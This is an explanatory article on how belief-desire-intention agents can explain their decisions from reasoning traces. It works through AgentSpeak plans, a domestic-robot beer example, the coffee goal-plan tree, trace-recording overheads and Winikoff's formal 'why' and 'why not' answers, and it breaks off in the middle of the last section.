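# Explaining the decisions of belief-desire-intention agents from their reasoning traces

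## What a belief-desire-intention agent is and how it chooses an action

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by matching stored plans against what it currently believes and what it is trying to achieve. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes early applications in air-traffic management, space shuttle diagnosis and telecommunications. The agent's beliefs, goals and plans are ordinary data that a programmer can read. If the agent also keeps a reasoning trace, a time-ordered record of its belief changes, plan choices and actions, someone puzzled by an action can look there for the reasons. Researchers who work on explanation in BDI agents study how to compute an answer to "why did you do that?" from this trace, and whether the answer is true and useful to the person who asked.

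The mental terms have technical meanings. A robot "believes" that there is beer in the fridge when its store of beliefs contains a statement saying so, which implies nothing about whether the robot has inner experience.

### Where the model comes from

The model began as a theory of human beings. The philosopher Bratman (1987) treated intentions as parts of partial plans of action, and as commitments that differ in kind from strong desires. Someone who has decided to take the morning train no longer weighs the train against the car. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) wrote that earlier plans settle questions about the future, and so raise the problem of how to carry them out, filter the possible solutions and guide action. The traveller, for example, has to work out how to reach the station, and turns down a breakfast meeting that would clash with the train.

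Once an agent settles a question, it has less left to think about, which is why the idea appealed to people who build machines with limited computing time. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlines an architecture in which a major function of the agent's plans is to limit how much more reasoning it has to do.

Rao and Georgeff made the engineering case for having all three components, using the example of a system that sequences aircraft arriving at an airport. No single sensor reading covers the whole wind field, so the system needs a component that stores information about the world and updates it as readings come in (beliefs). It also needs information about its objectives (desires). The wind can change while the system is calculating a landing sequence or while the aircraft are flying it. If the system recalculates after every change,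 it may spend its time calculating when it should be acting, but if it never recalculates, it may continue with a sequence that no longer works. Rao and Georgeff therefore proposed storing the chosen course of action (intentions) and reconsidering it only occasionally. In OASIS, the system then on trial at Sydney airport, the sequencing component kept to its schedule despite changes in the wind until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its assigned time.

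They also gave the three attitudes a formal logic, which represents an agent's situation as a set of possible worlds, each a branching tree of futures. Beliefs are represented by the worlds the agent takes to be possible, desires by the futures it would bring about, and intentions by the courses of action it has chosen. Full reasoning in such a logic can take unbounded time, so it is impractical for an agent that has to act. Rao and Georgeff therefore simplified the theory for practical use. They reduced beliefs to plain facts about the current state of the world, had programmers write the plans in advance, and represented intentions as stacks of plans in progress. The result was less expressive, but the program's state at any moment was a short list of readable items, which later work on explanation relies on.

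In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language built on these simplified ideas. Jason, a widely used platform for BDI agents, runs an extended version of it, and most of the code in this field looks like AgentSpeak.

### The parts of the program

A *belief* is a statement that the agent currently stores as true, though it may be false. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes beliefs as a view of the environment that may be partial or inaccurate. Many beliefs come from *percepts*, which are information the agent receives from its sensors or surroundings.

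A *goal* is a state or task that the agent is trying to bring about. Rao and Georgeff reserve the word "desire" for objectives that may conflict with one another, but *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, uses "desire" and "goal" interchangeably, and "goal" is the usual word in programming. The survey also distinguishes two kinds of goal. In some languages, a goal is a condition to make true, and the agent drops it once it believes the condition holds. In Jason and several others, a goal is closer to the name of a task, and the interpreter looks for a plan listed under that name without checking whether the task is already done.

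A *plan* is a stored recipe with three parts. The *trigger* is the event that calls for the plan, such as a new belief or a new goal. The *context condition* states what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable. The *body* is a list of steps, which may be actions, changes of belief or further goals. Here is one plan from the domestic robot program of Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*:

`+!has(owner,beer) : not at(fridge) <- .move_towards(fridge); !has(owner,beer).`

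The plus sign marks something new and the exclamation mark a goal, so the trigger is the arrival of the goal that the owner has a beer. The context condition stands between the colon and the arrow, and the body follows the arrow, with a semicolon between steps. Under this plan, when the robot gets the goal that the owner has a beer and does not believe it is at the fridge, it moves towards the fridge and then takes up the same goal again, which makes it choose afresh after moving.

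De Silva and colleagues explain that in many of these languages, "not" means only that a statement is absent from the agent's beliefs and does not follow from them. The condition `not at(fridge)` is therefore true for a robot that has no information about its position, as well as for one that correctly believes it is in the hall.

A plan is *relevant* when its trigger matches the current event, and *applicable* when its context condition also holds. Several plans may be applicable at once, so the agent uses a *selection function* to pick one. On most current platforms, the default is simply to take the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. The chosen plan becomes an *intention*, which is a plan the agent has committed to and is carrying out. If a step in that plan is itself a goal, the agent finds a plan for that goal too and stacks it on top of the first.

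### One decision cycle of the domestic robot

The domestic robot is a standard teaching example. Jason's *Examples and Exercises*, the page of code that accompanies the platform's textbook, lists it under the chapter on the language and again under the four chapters that follow. Davies and Esfandiari's adaptation has seven plans. New beliefs trigger two of them, p1 and p2:

- p1, `+ask(owner,beer) : true <- !has(owner,beer)`. When the owner asks for beer, whatever the circumstances, adopt the goal that the owner has a beer.
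- p2, `+stock(beer,0) : true <- -available(beer,fridge)`. When the belief arrives that the stock of beer is zero, delete the belief that beer is available in the fridge.

The other five all have the trigger `+!has(owner,beer)` and differ in their context conditions and bodies.

| Plan | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
| p3 | `not has(beer) & available(beer,fridge) & at(fridge)`: the robot has no beer, there is beer in the fridge, and the robot is at the fridge | `.open(fridge); .get(beer); !has(owner,beer)`: open the fridge, take a beer, take up the goal again |
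| p4 | `not at(fridge)`: the robot is not at the fridge | `.move_towards(fridge); !has(owner,beer)`: move towards the fridge, take up the goal again |
| p5 | `at(fridge) & not available(beer,fridge)`: the robot is at the fridge and there is no beer in it | `.order(beer,5)`: order five beers |
| p6 | `has(beer) & not at(owner)`: the robot has a beer and is not with the owner | `.move_towards(owner); !has(owner,beer)`: move towards the owner, take up the goal again |
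| p7 | `has(beer) & at(owner)`: the robot has a beer and is with the owner | `.deliver(owner,beer); -has(beer)`: hand over the beer, delete the belief that the robot has one |

In the run that Davies and Esfandiari report, the robot starts out believing that there is one beer in the fridge and ends by ordering more. The next table covers the run up to the order and omits the cycles that are irrelevant to the order. The third column lists the beliefs that determine which of the five plans the robot chooses. The robot has no beer at any point, so p6 and p7 are never applicable.

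| Cycle | Change of belief | Beliefs that matter to the choice | Plan chosen | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds `stock(beer,1)` and `available(beer,fridge)` | Beer in the fridge; not at the fridge | None | None |
| 3 | Adds `ask(owner,beer)` | Beer in the fridge; not at the fridge | p1 | Adopt the goal `has(owner,beer)` |
| 4 | None | Beer in the fridge; not at the fridge | p4 | Move towards the fridge |
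| 8 | Adds `at(fridge)` and `stock(beer,0)`; removes `available(beer,fridge)` | No beer in the fridge; at the fridge | p5 | Order five beers |

Cycle 8 shows each stage of a decision:

1. *Perceive.* New information arrives. The robot now stores the beliefs that it is at the fridge and that the stock is zero, and no longer stores the belief that beer is available.
2. *Pick an event.* Plan p4 ended by raising the goal `has(owner,beer)` again, and the robot takes up that event. The news about the stock is an event as well, but it has to wait until cycle 9.
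3. *Find the relevant plans.* Five plans have a matching trigger, p3 to p7.
4. *Filter by context.* Plan p3 drops out because it requires available beer, p4 because the robot is at the fridge, and p6 and p7 because the robot has no beer. Only p5 is left.
5. *Select.* With a single applicable plan the selection function has nothing to decide, and p5 becomes an intention.
6. *Execute a step.* The only step in p5 is the order, and the robot places it.

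Then the cycle starts again. In cycle 9, the robot handles the waiting event about the stock by running p2, whose only step is to delete a belief that is already gone.

The robot's choice depended on a single belief. If it had still believed `available(beer,fridge)` in cycle 8, p3 would have been applicable and p5 would not, and the robot would have opened the fridge. Because the robot acts on its beliefs about the fridge, whether or not they are true, it would have placed the same order through the same reasoning if a faulty sensor had wrongly reported an empty shelf.

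### The goal-plan tree and the coffee scenario

The robot never had more than one applicable plan. A choice between several is harder to explain, and the standard example comes from *Why Bad Coffee?* by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues. Jo, an academic visiting another university, needs coffee. Ann, a colleague, has a pod machine in her office. A kitchen nearby has a free machine that makes bad coffee and requires a staff card. A shop a few buildings away sells good coffee.

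Winikoff and colleagues set the options out as a *goal-plan tree*, a diagram of how a goal breaks down into alternatives, sub-goals and actions. In words, theirs looks like this:

```
Get coffee                                            CHOICE
|-- Kitchen coffee (if a staff card is available)     SEQUENCE
|   |-- Get a staff card                              CHOICE
|   |   |-- Take own card (if Jo has one)
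|   |   `-- Borrow a card (if a colleague is available)
|   |-- Go to the kitchen
|   `-- Get coffee there
|-- Office coffee (if Ann is in her office)           SEQUENCE
|   |-- Go to the office
|   |-- Take a pod
|   `-- Get coffee there
`-- Shop coffee (if Jo has money)                     SEQUENCE
    |-- Go to the shop
    |-- Pay
    `-- Get coffee there
```

At a choice node (called an OR node in the literature), the agent carries out one child whose condition it believes is true. At a sequence node, it carries out every child from top to bottom. The leaves of the tree are actions. Each action may have a *pre-condition*, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and a *post-condition*, which is true afterwards. For example, going to the kitchen has the post-condition that Jo is in the kitchen. Getting coffee there has the pre-condition that Jo is in the kitchen and has a card.

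The tree corresponds closely to an AgentSpeak-style program. A goal with several plans is a choice node, each plan's context condition is the condition on its branch, and the plan's body is a sequence. The match is not perfect, because the domestic robot's plans keep raising the goal they started from. A complete tree for that program would never end, so a diagram has to stop after one round.

If an action in the tree fails, the sequence that contains it fails too, and the agent goes back up to the nearest choice node and tries another option. For example, suppose Ann has left for a meeting by the time Jo reaches her office. Jo cannot take a pod, so the office plan fails and Jo goes to the shop instead.

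Conditions alone do not determine what Jo does when more than one of them holds. Winikoff and colleagues therefore label each option with its effects on what Jo cares about:

| Option | Condition | Quality | Cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Bad | None | From Jo's starting point to the kitchen |
| Ann's office | Ann is in her office | Good | None | From Jo's starting point to the office |
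| Shop | Jo has money | Very good | High | From Jo's starting point to the shop |

Quality matters most to Jo, then money, then distance. Jo prefers both the office and the shop to the kitchen because the kitchen's coffee is very poor. Whether Jo prefers the office or the shop depends on the situation, such as how much money Jo has and where Jo is. Following work in psychology on how people explain their own behaviour, Winikoff and colleagues call a stated preference like these a *valuing* when it serves as a reason.

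*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) keeps the scenario and refines the types of node. When the agent must carry out all of a node's children, it does so either in a fixed order (*seq*) or in any order (*all*). Choices come in three types. In a *one* node, the agent may take any child whose condition holds. In a *sone* node, it considers the children in a set order and takes the first whose condition holds, much as Jason's default rule does with the plans in a file. In an *xone* node, the conditions exclude one another, as they do for the robot's plans p3, p4 and p5, so at most one child is ever available. The type of choice affects what counts as a reason, because a preference can explain a choice only when the agent had more than one option.

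### The claim that these agents can explain themselves

Rao and Georgeff noted in 1995 that a system can behave as the theory describes without separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. They still recommended having them, partly because identifiable beliefs and intentions are useful when the system has to communicate with people. Claims about this benefit have since become stronger. Agiollo and Omicini cite intelligibility among the advantages that advocates see in BDI agents. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, expect explicit models of mental states to make an agent's deliberation transparent. Davies and Esfandiari make the strongest claim, suggesting that BDI agents support explainability "by design" because the architecture records reasoning steps such as the choice of a plan for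 a goal.

The two examples give considerable support for this. The robot's order can be traced to one missing belief, and the tree shows how the conditions and effects of Jo's options differ. Winikoff and colleagues also argue that explanations in terms of beliefs, desires and valuings should be easy to follow because people explain their own actions in those terms. But both examples are tiny, and the reader sees the full program alongside the behaviour. The owner who finds five beers on order has seen neither the robot's plans nor its beliefs, and may want to know something else, such as why the robot did not ask first.

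## What a reasoning trace records and what it leaves out

Answering the owner's question about the five beers requires a reasoning trace, a record made while the robot was running. The robot's memory holds only its current beliefs, and the belief that mattered in cycle 8 may have changed again since.

An *action log* records much less. For the domestic robot, it would contain the move towards the fridge and the order, but not the fact that a missing belief led to the order. Adding the robot's internal instructions to the log doesn't fix this. In cycle 9, for example, the instruction is to delete a belief that is already gone. Anyone working backwards from the instructions would wrongly restore that belief just before cycle 9. For this reason, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, store the change that each step actually made, which in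 cycle 9 is none.

A *full memory dump* copies the agent's whole state at every step. It preserves every belief, but takes too much time and storage for most running agents.

The *program text* covers every possible run. Plan p4 appears once in the robot's program, whereas the trace has an entry for each use of the plan, with the time and the actual values. Explanations usually need both the program and the trace, because a plan that the agent rejected may not appear in the trace, and its context condition is then only in the program. Davies and Esfandiari avoid this problem by logging each plan's trigger, context condition and body when the agent loads it, so their trace contains a copy of the program.

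### The terms of a trace

Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, defines a trace exactly for a small language based on AgentSpeak. The definition attaches a trace term to the interpreter's execution rules, so that running a program also produces its trace.

| Term | What it records |
|---|---|
| `test✓_N(c)`, `test✗_N(c)` | The agent tested condition c in the body of a plan, and c held or did not hold |
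| `act✓_N(A, B, B′)` | Action A succeeded and changed the agent's beliefs from B to B′ |
| `act✗_N(A, B)` | Action A failed because its pre-condition was false |
| `addb_N(b, B, B′)`, `delb_N(b, B, B′)` | The agent added or deleted belief b |
| `call_N(Δ, B, B′, Tr′)` | The agent took up a goal; Δ is the set of applicable plans, and Tr′ is the trace of everything it then did for that goal |
| `true_N` | The agent executed an empty plan body |
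| `Tr1; Tr2` | One piece of trace followed by another |

N is a step number that increases during the run. No term represents a percept. Winikoff treats percepts as effects of actions, so when the robot reaches the fridge and finds it empty, that information appears as the difference between B and B′ in the term for the move.

The call term does most of the work in an explanation, and the coffee scenario shows why. Suppose Jo's program lists the kitchen plan first, then Ann's office, then the shop. Ann is out. Jo has money but no staff card, and a colleague who could lend one is available. Jo goes to borrow the card, finds that the colleague has just left, and ends up at the shop. Laid out as a tree, the trace looks like this:

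```
call 1   get coffee                 applicable plans: kitchen, shop
|-- call 2   get a staff card       applicable plans: borrow a card
|   `-- act 3   borrow a card       failed
|-- act 4   go to the shop          succeeded
|-- act 5   pay                     succeeded
`-- act 6   get coffee there        succeeded
```

The office plan is missing from the set of applicable plans at step 1, so its context condition was false. The kitchen plan is in the set, so Jo could use it, and Jo went to the shop only after it failed. Without the set, a reader would have to work out again which plans were applicable, using the beliefs Jo held at step 1 rather than those Jo held after the failure. Winikoff's interpreter fixes the set when the agent takes up the goal and keeps the unused plans as backups. Some BDI platforms check the conditions later, so they would have to store the set at a different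 point.

The trace's nesting also records which goal each step served. A flat list of the same run would contain a failed attempt to borrow a card, going to the shop, paying and getting coffee. It wouldn't show whether Jo wanted the card for the coffee or for something else, such as the photocopier. In the nested trace, the failed borrowing is inside the goal of getting a card, which is inside the goal of getting coffee. To explain why a goal failed, a program can go straight to the part of the trace inside that goal's call term.

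Winikoff suggests collecting the trace either by modifying an existing interpreter or by writing a second interpreter on top of the language. He concedes that the second approach is inefficient and suits prototypes and small programs. If the trace's terms are recorded exactly as defined, they are also bulky, because most contain two complete copies of the agent's beliefs.

### Recording only the changes

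Omniscient debugging records a run so that a programmer can move backwards through it as well as forwards. This is useful because running an agent again often produces a different run, because its environment changes, several agents may take their turns in a different order, and some programs choose at random. The method had a reputation for being slow, as recorders for ordinary languages such as Java had slowed programs down by factors of 2 to 300.

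Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker reasoned that recording a BDI agent would involve less overhead, because its decisions consist of fairly few, large events. Their recorder stores each change to the agent's beliefs and goals, along with incoming percepts and messages. To rebuild an earlier moment, it starts from a known state and applies or undoes the changes in between. For example, it can start from the end of the domestic robot's cycle 8 and undo three changes, removing "at the fridge" and "stock is zero" and restoring "beer is available". This gives the beliefs the robot held just before it found the fridge empty.

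The recorder has to be part of the interpreter because some changes to the agent's state do not correspond to any line of the program. In GOAL, a BDI-style language, for example, the interpreter automatically drops a goal once the agent has achieved it.

They measured the overhead of recording on four GOAL agents controlling characters in the video game Unreal Tournament 3. For each type of recording, the table gives the four agents' combined total, averaged over ten one-minute runs.

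| What the recorder stored | Decision cycles in a minute | Storage for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Percepts and messages | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| The same, plus changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The same, plus the place in the program being executed | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| The full state every time | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Recording changes and program locations took about 10% of the agents' cycles, and recording full copies took about 90%. Storing only percepts and messages took almost none, but to see an earlier state the programmer has to restart the agent and feed it the same inputs. Replaying a one-minute run this way took about 2.5 seconds, compared with half a second for reversing the whole run from stored changes, and replaying fails if the agent makes any random choices.

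A recorder that slows an agent down could also change what the agent does. To check for this, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker used 84 single-agent and 42 three-agent programs that first-year students had written for Blocks World for Teams, a simulation in which robots search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. They ran the students' tests 100 times on each program to collect its failures. Then they counted how many more runs it took to see all of those failures again, with the recorder off and with it on. The final experiment required almost 23,000 runs and about 330 hours.

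Every failure still occurred with recording on, and no new ones appeared. Single-agent programs showed all their failures on every run. The three-agent programs needed 11 runs on average and as many as 300 in a few cases. Recording made no statistically significant difference to the number of runs needed (p = 0.43). These figures exclude a few extreme cases that needed more than 500 runs.

For debugging, this is good evidence. It is weaker evidence that recording leaves a run unchanged, because the study compared sets of failed tests, not sequences of actions. The single-agent programs averaged only 0.3 failures each, which left little to compare. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker also describe the block world as rather static. They did not repeat the failure test in a fast game, where an agent that loses a tenth of its cycles might well act differently.

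### Several intentions at once

Winikoff's call term assumes that the agent finishes with a goal before doing anything else. Many agents switch between goals instead. A robot might take one step towards fetching beer and the next towards finding a charger.

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, adapted the recorder to Gwendolen, a BDI language in which agents switch between intentions in this way. Besides actions, their trace has an entry whenever the agent:

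- creates an intention;
- selects the intention to work on next;
- finds that a plan's context condition holds;
- generates the set of applicable plans for an intention;
- selects one of those plans;
- adds steps to an intention or removes them.

Gwendolen creates or modifies an intention for nearly every change to a belief or goal, so the trace needs no separate entry for most of those changes. Each intention has an ID number. If the robot moves towards the hall to reach its charger and its owner asks why, the explainer looks back from that move for the latest plan selection with the same ID and skips the entries about beer.

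Their recorder logs a context condition only when it holds. That was enough for the questions they wanted to answer, which were all about why something happened. To find out why the robot ignored a plan, someone would have to work out afterwards which condition had failed. The trace also grows quickly. In one of their printed samples, seven entries record an agent adopting a single goal, to hold some rubble.

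### Agents designed to keep a record

Programmers can also plan for explanation when they build the agent. In an early system by Harbers, they did so by hand, writing a logging instruction next to each decision that might need explaining. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, moved this job into the part of the agent that manages goals and plans. They call their design TriQPAN, after the five steps that every decision goes through. When the agent chooses a plan, the steps are:

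1. *Trigger.* An event starts the decision, here an internal request to review plans.
2. *Query.* The agent looks up the goals that have no plan yet, and the applicable plans for each.
3. *Process.* It compares the plans.
4. *Action.* It attaches the winning plan to the goal.
5. *Notify.* It announces what has changed, and sends out a record of the trigger, the query results, the actions and the criterion it used.

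The announcement at the end of one decision can trigger the next, so adopting a goal leads to activating it and then to choosing a plan. Each decision may depend only on its trigger and its query results, so the same inputs always produce the same actions. A programmer can therefore rerun a recorded decision to check that it matches the log.

Rodriguez and colleagues built the design into SARL, an agent programming language, and tried it on the coffee scenario. Their agent rates each plan by multiplying a score for quality, a score for cost, and a 1 or 0 for whether the plan is possible. The kitchen gets 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3. Ann's office would get 0.5, but Ann is out, so it gets 0. The record includes the formula and all of these numbers, so a reader can see how close the choice was.

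In the sample code, the programmer typed the criterion "highest applicability" as text on the line above the calculation, and nothing connects the two. If someone later changed the calculation but not the text, the agent would keep logging the old reason.

The SARL version stores its records in a database built for *event sourcing*, a method in which a program records every change as an event and computes its current state from those events. Davies and Esfandiari applied the method to Jason in *Event Sourcing in Jason* (2024). Their later work on explanation cites this kind of reconstruction as a way to find out which intention produced an action when the log doesn't link them directly. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) applies event sourcing to agents that call language models, and treats the log as the primary copy of the agent's state. This is useful for producing reliable explanations because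 the agent cannot act on a change that is missing from the log, as it could if the log were only a by-product.

### Conditions, choices and percepts that the trace does not explain

Even a careful trace has gaps, and some are easier to fill than others.

Jason lets programmers write rules that derive one statement from others. Suppose the domestic robot had a rule that beer is available whenever the stock is above zero, instead of a stored belief about availability. When the stock fell to zero, the log would record only the change in stock, so an explainer searching for the moment when beer stopped being available would find no such event. Davies and Esfandiari propose logging the results of rules as if they were belief changes. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) expands a simple rule when all its premises are stored beliefs, but leaves out rules that refer to themselves,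 contain "not" or can succeed in several ways. This gap in the log looks fixable in principle, because anyone with the program and the rebuilt beliefs can apply the rules again.

A choice between applicable plans is harder to explain. The trace may show that two plans were applicable and which one the agent took, but not why. Jason's default rule is to take the plan that comes first in the file. Citing that rule gives a true explanation but not a very informative one, since the order may reflect the programmer's preference or may be an accident of editing. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues therefore cite a preference in Jason explanations only if someone has separately supplied information about preferences, for example through TriQPAN's ratings.

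The trace also leaves out what happened before a percept reached the agent. In the scheme of Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, a chain of "why" questions about a belief that came from outside ends with the single word "percept". If the robot stops believing that beer is available, the trace records when this happened, but not whether a guest took the last bottle or a camera misread the shelf. If the percept came from a trained vision system, the trace omits that system's computation. The trace also does not necessarily connect a percept with the agent's own earlier actions. For example, the fridge may be empty because the robot took the last beer an hour ago. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues list links of this type, from past actions to the belief changes that trigger plans, as future work.

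### Why the programmer wrote the plan

The owner might also ask why the robot ordered five beers and not two. Plan p5 contains the instruction `order(beer,5)`, and no belief or goal in the run affects the number. Whoever wrote the plan presumably had a reason for choosing five, but the robot did not need it to place the order.

Researchers met this problem before BDI agents, in MYCIN, a 1970s program that used several hundred if-then rules to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply.

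Clancey tried to use these rules to teach medical students, and explained what was missing from them in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule excluded tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight because the drug builds up in growing bones and teeth and permanently stains the teeth, but the rule included only the age and the drug. MYCIN could apply it correctly without the reason, but couldn't give the reason to a student who asked. Another rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism. The age check kept MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but in the rule it looked like medical evidence.

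*Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a page on the GOAL project's wiki, reports that people came to see MYCIN's explanations as useful mainly to developers who were debugging it. This fits Clancey's criticism, since the developers were the people most likely to already know why a rule was there. The page also describes a 2006 proposal by Taylor and colleagues, who concluded that an agent's trace could not answer all of its users' questions. They wanted to add the reasons behind the agent's design, background knowledge of the domain, and knowledge of what the user can see on the screen and how to present an explanation.

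A programmer could attach a note to p5 saying that the shop sells beer in fives. The owner would then get an answer, but the robot does not use the note when placing the order, so the owner could not confirm from the trace that the note was true.

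## Answering "why" and "why not" from the trace

A trace may have thousands of entries, but only a few bear on any one action. BDI researchers took their method of finding those few from debugging, where programmers face the same search when a program goes wrong. The method draws on a debugger called the Whyline and on a proposal by Hindriks for agent programs.

### The Whyline and "Debugging is explaining"

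Ko and Myers's *Designing the Whyline* (2004) starts from the observation that debugging begins with a question about what a program did, such as why a button had no effect. With an ordinary debugger, the programmer has to guess which lines of code are responsible and then inspect them. Ko and Myers later reported in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (2010) that developers' first guesses were wrong almost 90% of the time.

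The first Whyline worked with Alice, a language for making animated 3D worlds. The programmer pauses the animation, presses a "why" button and picks from a menu of questions about things that happened or could have happened. One participant was building a Pac-Man game and expected Pac to shrink when the ghost touched him. She chose "why didn't Pac resize", and the tool showed the condition that had blocked the resizing and the event behind it, which was that Pac had eaten the big dot earlier. The code was correct, and she had either missed the dot or forgotten what it did.

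Ko and Myers sort the possible answers into three kinds: the programmer is mistaken about what happened, the event always or never happens, or a chain of earlier events led to it. All three reappear in the work on agents.

Programmers using the Whyline found the error 7.8 times faster on average in six debugging situations that came up both with and without the tool. This is the source of the "factor of 8" that later papers quote. Whyline users also finished 40% more of the game in 90 minutes. But the comparison involved only five programmers with the tool and four without it, and Ko and Myers were still changing the tool between sessions.

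Ko and Myers ran a better test with a Java version in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009). They gave 20 programmers two real bug reports from a program of 150,000 lines. Half used the Whyline and half used a conventional debugger with the same interface. All ten Whyline users solved the first task, compared with three of the other ten, and they took about half as long. On the harder second task, four Whyline users succeeded and nobody in the other group did, with no difference in speed. The tool helped people find the faulty method, but it often didn't help them understand what was wrong with it, because it had no information about what the program was supposed to do.

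Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, proposed asking agent programs the same kind of question, apparently without knowing of the Whyline. He argued that an agent's behaviour basically comes from the beliefs and goals that give it reasons to act and from the evaluation of the rules in its program. He therefore explained an action by citing the condition of the rule that applied and the action's pre-condition. This suits GOAL, where a rule is roughly one condition paired with one response, but it does not cover AgentSpeak plans with several steps or plans used only because another one failed. Winikoff's 2017 paper, which defined the trace terms, extended Hindriks's informal scheme to these cases, gave it exact definitions and implemented it.

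### Explanations as earlier choice points

Winikoff treats the rules of the language as a description of every run the program could have had. An earlier choice in the run explains an action if a different choice would not have led to that action. "Choice" here includes both which plan the agent selects and whether a step succeeds or fails. For example, Jo's failure to borrow a card explains the trip to the coffee shop, because with a card Jo would have gone to the kitchen.

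This gives a standard for judging a method of answering questions. A method is *complete* for a type of question if and only if it can provide every possible explanation, meaning every earlier point where a different choice would have affected the answer. Winikoff left stating and proving a completeness theorem for his own definitions to future work.

Most actions depend on many earlier points, so a complete list would be long. Winikoff therefore answers with the nearest choice point and lets the programmer ask "why" again about any part of the answer. The chain of questions ends at the initial goal, where the only answer is that the programmer specified it.

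There are four main questions. Below, S is a step, C is a condition and N is a point in the trace. Winikoff marks the negative questions with a line over S or C, which `whynot` replaces here.

| Question | Symbol |
|---|---|
| Why did you do S at N? | `why_N(S)` |
| Why did you not do S at N? | `whynot_N(S)` |
| Why did you believe C at N? | `why_N(C)` |
| Why did you not believe C at N? | `whynot_N(C)` |

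An answer consists of earlier steps (`S_N`) and earlier beliefs (`C_N`), joined by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨). The programmer can ask about any of these next. An answer can also be ⊥, which means that the question is mistaken, as when someone asks why the agent did something it never did. The answer ⊤ means that what the programmer asked about was inevitable.

### "Why did you do that?"

Suppose the agent took up goal t at point N0 and chose plan π for it, and that the body of π contains the steps S1 to Sk followed by S. The answer to why it did S is:

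```
why_N(S) = !t_N0 ∧ whyΔ_N0(π) ∧ why✓(S1) ∧ ... ∧ why✓(Sk)
```

In words, the agent did S because it took up the goal, because it selected this plan, and because every step before S in the plan succeeded. The middle part has a definition of its own. If G is a plan's context condition and P its body, then:

```
whyΔ_N(πj) = (Gj)_N ∧ one of these for each relevant plan πi listed before πj:
                        why✗(Pi)   if πi was applicable
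                        (¬Gi)_N    if πi was not applicable
```

The agent selected the plan because the plan's context condition held and each relevant plan earlier in the file either was unusable or had already failed. This explanation assumes the default selection function, which takes the first applicable plan.

The remaining symbols, `why✓` and `why✗`, explain why a step succeeded or failed.

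| Step | Why it succeeded | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Its pre-condition was true | Its pre-condition was false |
| Test of a condition | The condition held | The condition did not hold |
| Adding or deleting a belief | ⊤, since it always succeeds | ⊥, since it cannot fail |
| Goal | The reasons why the agent selected the plan that worked, and why that plan succeeded | No plan was applicable, or the reasons why each applicable plan failed |

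When a sequence of steps fails, the explanation covers the step that failed and the success of the steps before it.

Jo's run, in which borrowing a card failed at step 3 and the shop plan was the last in the file, shows how the parts fit together. The formula gives this answer to "why did you go to the shop?":

```
!get_coffee_1 ∧ has_money_1 ∧ (¬pre(borrow_card))_3 ∧ (¬ann_in_office)_1
```

Jo wanted coffee and had money. The kitchen plan failed because the pre-condition for borrowing a card was false, and the office plan was unusable because Ann was out. Going to the shop is the first step of the shop plan, so there are no earlier steps to explain.

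The answer leaves out that Jo had no staff card of their own. When a goal fails, the definition covers why the applicable plans failed, but not plans that were never applicable. Winikoff notes that a programmer might also want to know about those plans, and that they would be easy to add.

### Questions about beliefs

For "why do you believe C?", the definition distinguishes three cases. If C has been true since the start of the run, the answer is just that (`C≤N`). If the agent does not believe C, the answer is ⊥. Otherwise some step made C true at an earlier point N1, and it has stayed true since:

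```
why_N(C) = S_N1 ∧ (C0)_N1
```

Here S is the step that made C true, and C0 is whatever else already had to be true for S to be enough. The domestic robot ordered beer because it believed that it was at the fridge and that there was no beer there. Both halves of this condition became true when it arrived, so the answer is just the move towards the fridge. If the robot had already believed that there was no beer, the move would have made only the first half true. The answer would then include that earlier belief as C0, and the owner could ask about it next. In Hindriks's version, the answer is the change of belief, with no counterpart to C0.

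Winikoff deliberately left this answer incomplete by his own standard. Suppose a robot picks up a beer at step 10 and still believes at step 50 that it has one. It might have handed the beer over at any of the 39 steps in between, so a complete answer would explain why each of those steps happened as it did. A programmer who asks about the belief almost certainly wants to know about step 10, which would be hard to find among the other 39 explanations.

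"Why don't you believe C?" is harder. Hindriks treated it as the question "why do you believe not-C?", which works well when the agent once believed C and then stopped. It works badly when C has never been true. Asked in cycle 8 why it does not believe that it has a beer, the domestic robot could only reply that it never has had one. Winikoff therefore adds a second type of explanation, that the agent failed to do something that would have made C true:

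```
whynot_N(C) = why_N(¬C) ∨ whynot_N′(S), for any step S in the program
              that contributes towards C, and any earlier point N′
```

In the robot's program, plan p3 includes taking a beer. The robot did not use p3 in cycle 4 because it was not yet at the fridge, and did not use it in cycle 8 because it no longer believed there was any beer. The owner might want either explanation. Winikoff calls such explanations speculative because they depend on guessing which plan should have run and when, and a larger program would produce many more of them. He suggests giving them only on request, or when C has never held.

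### "Why didn't you do that?"

An agent leaves an endless number of things undone, so Winikoff assumes that the question comes up because the agent did something else that the programmer did not expect. The definition first finds the goal t that led to the unexpected step, and the point N0 at which the agent took it up. Then it looks for a plan for the same goal whose body P contains the missing step S:

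```
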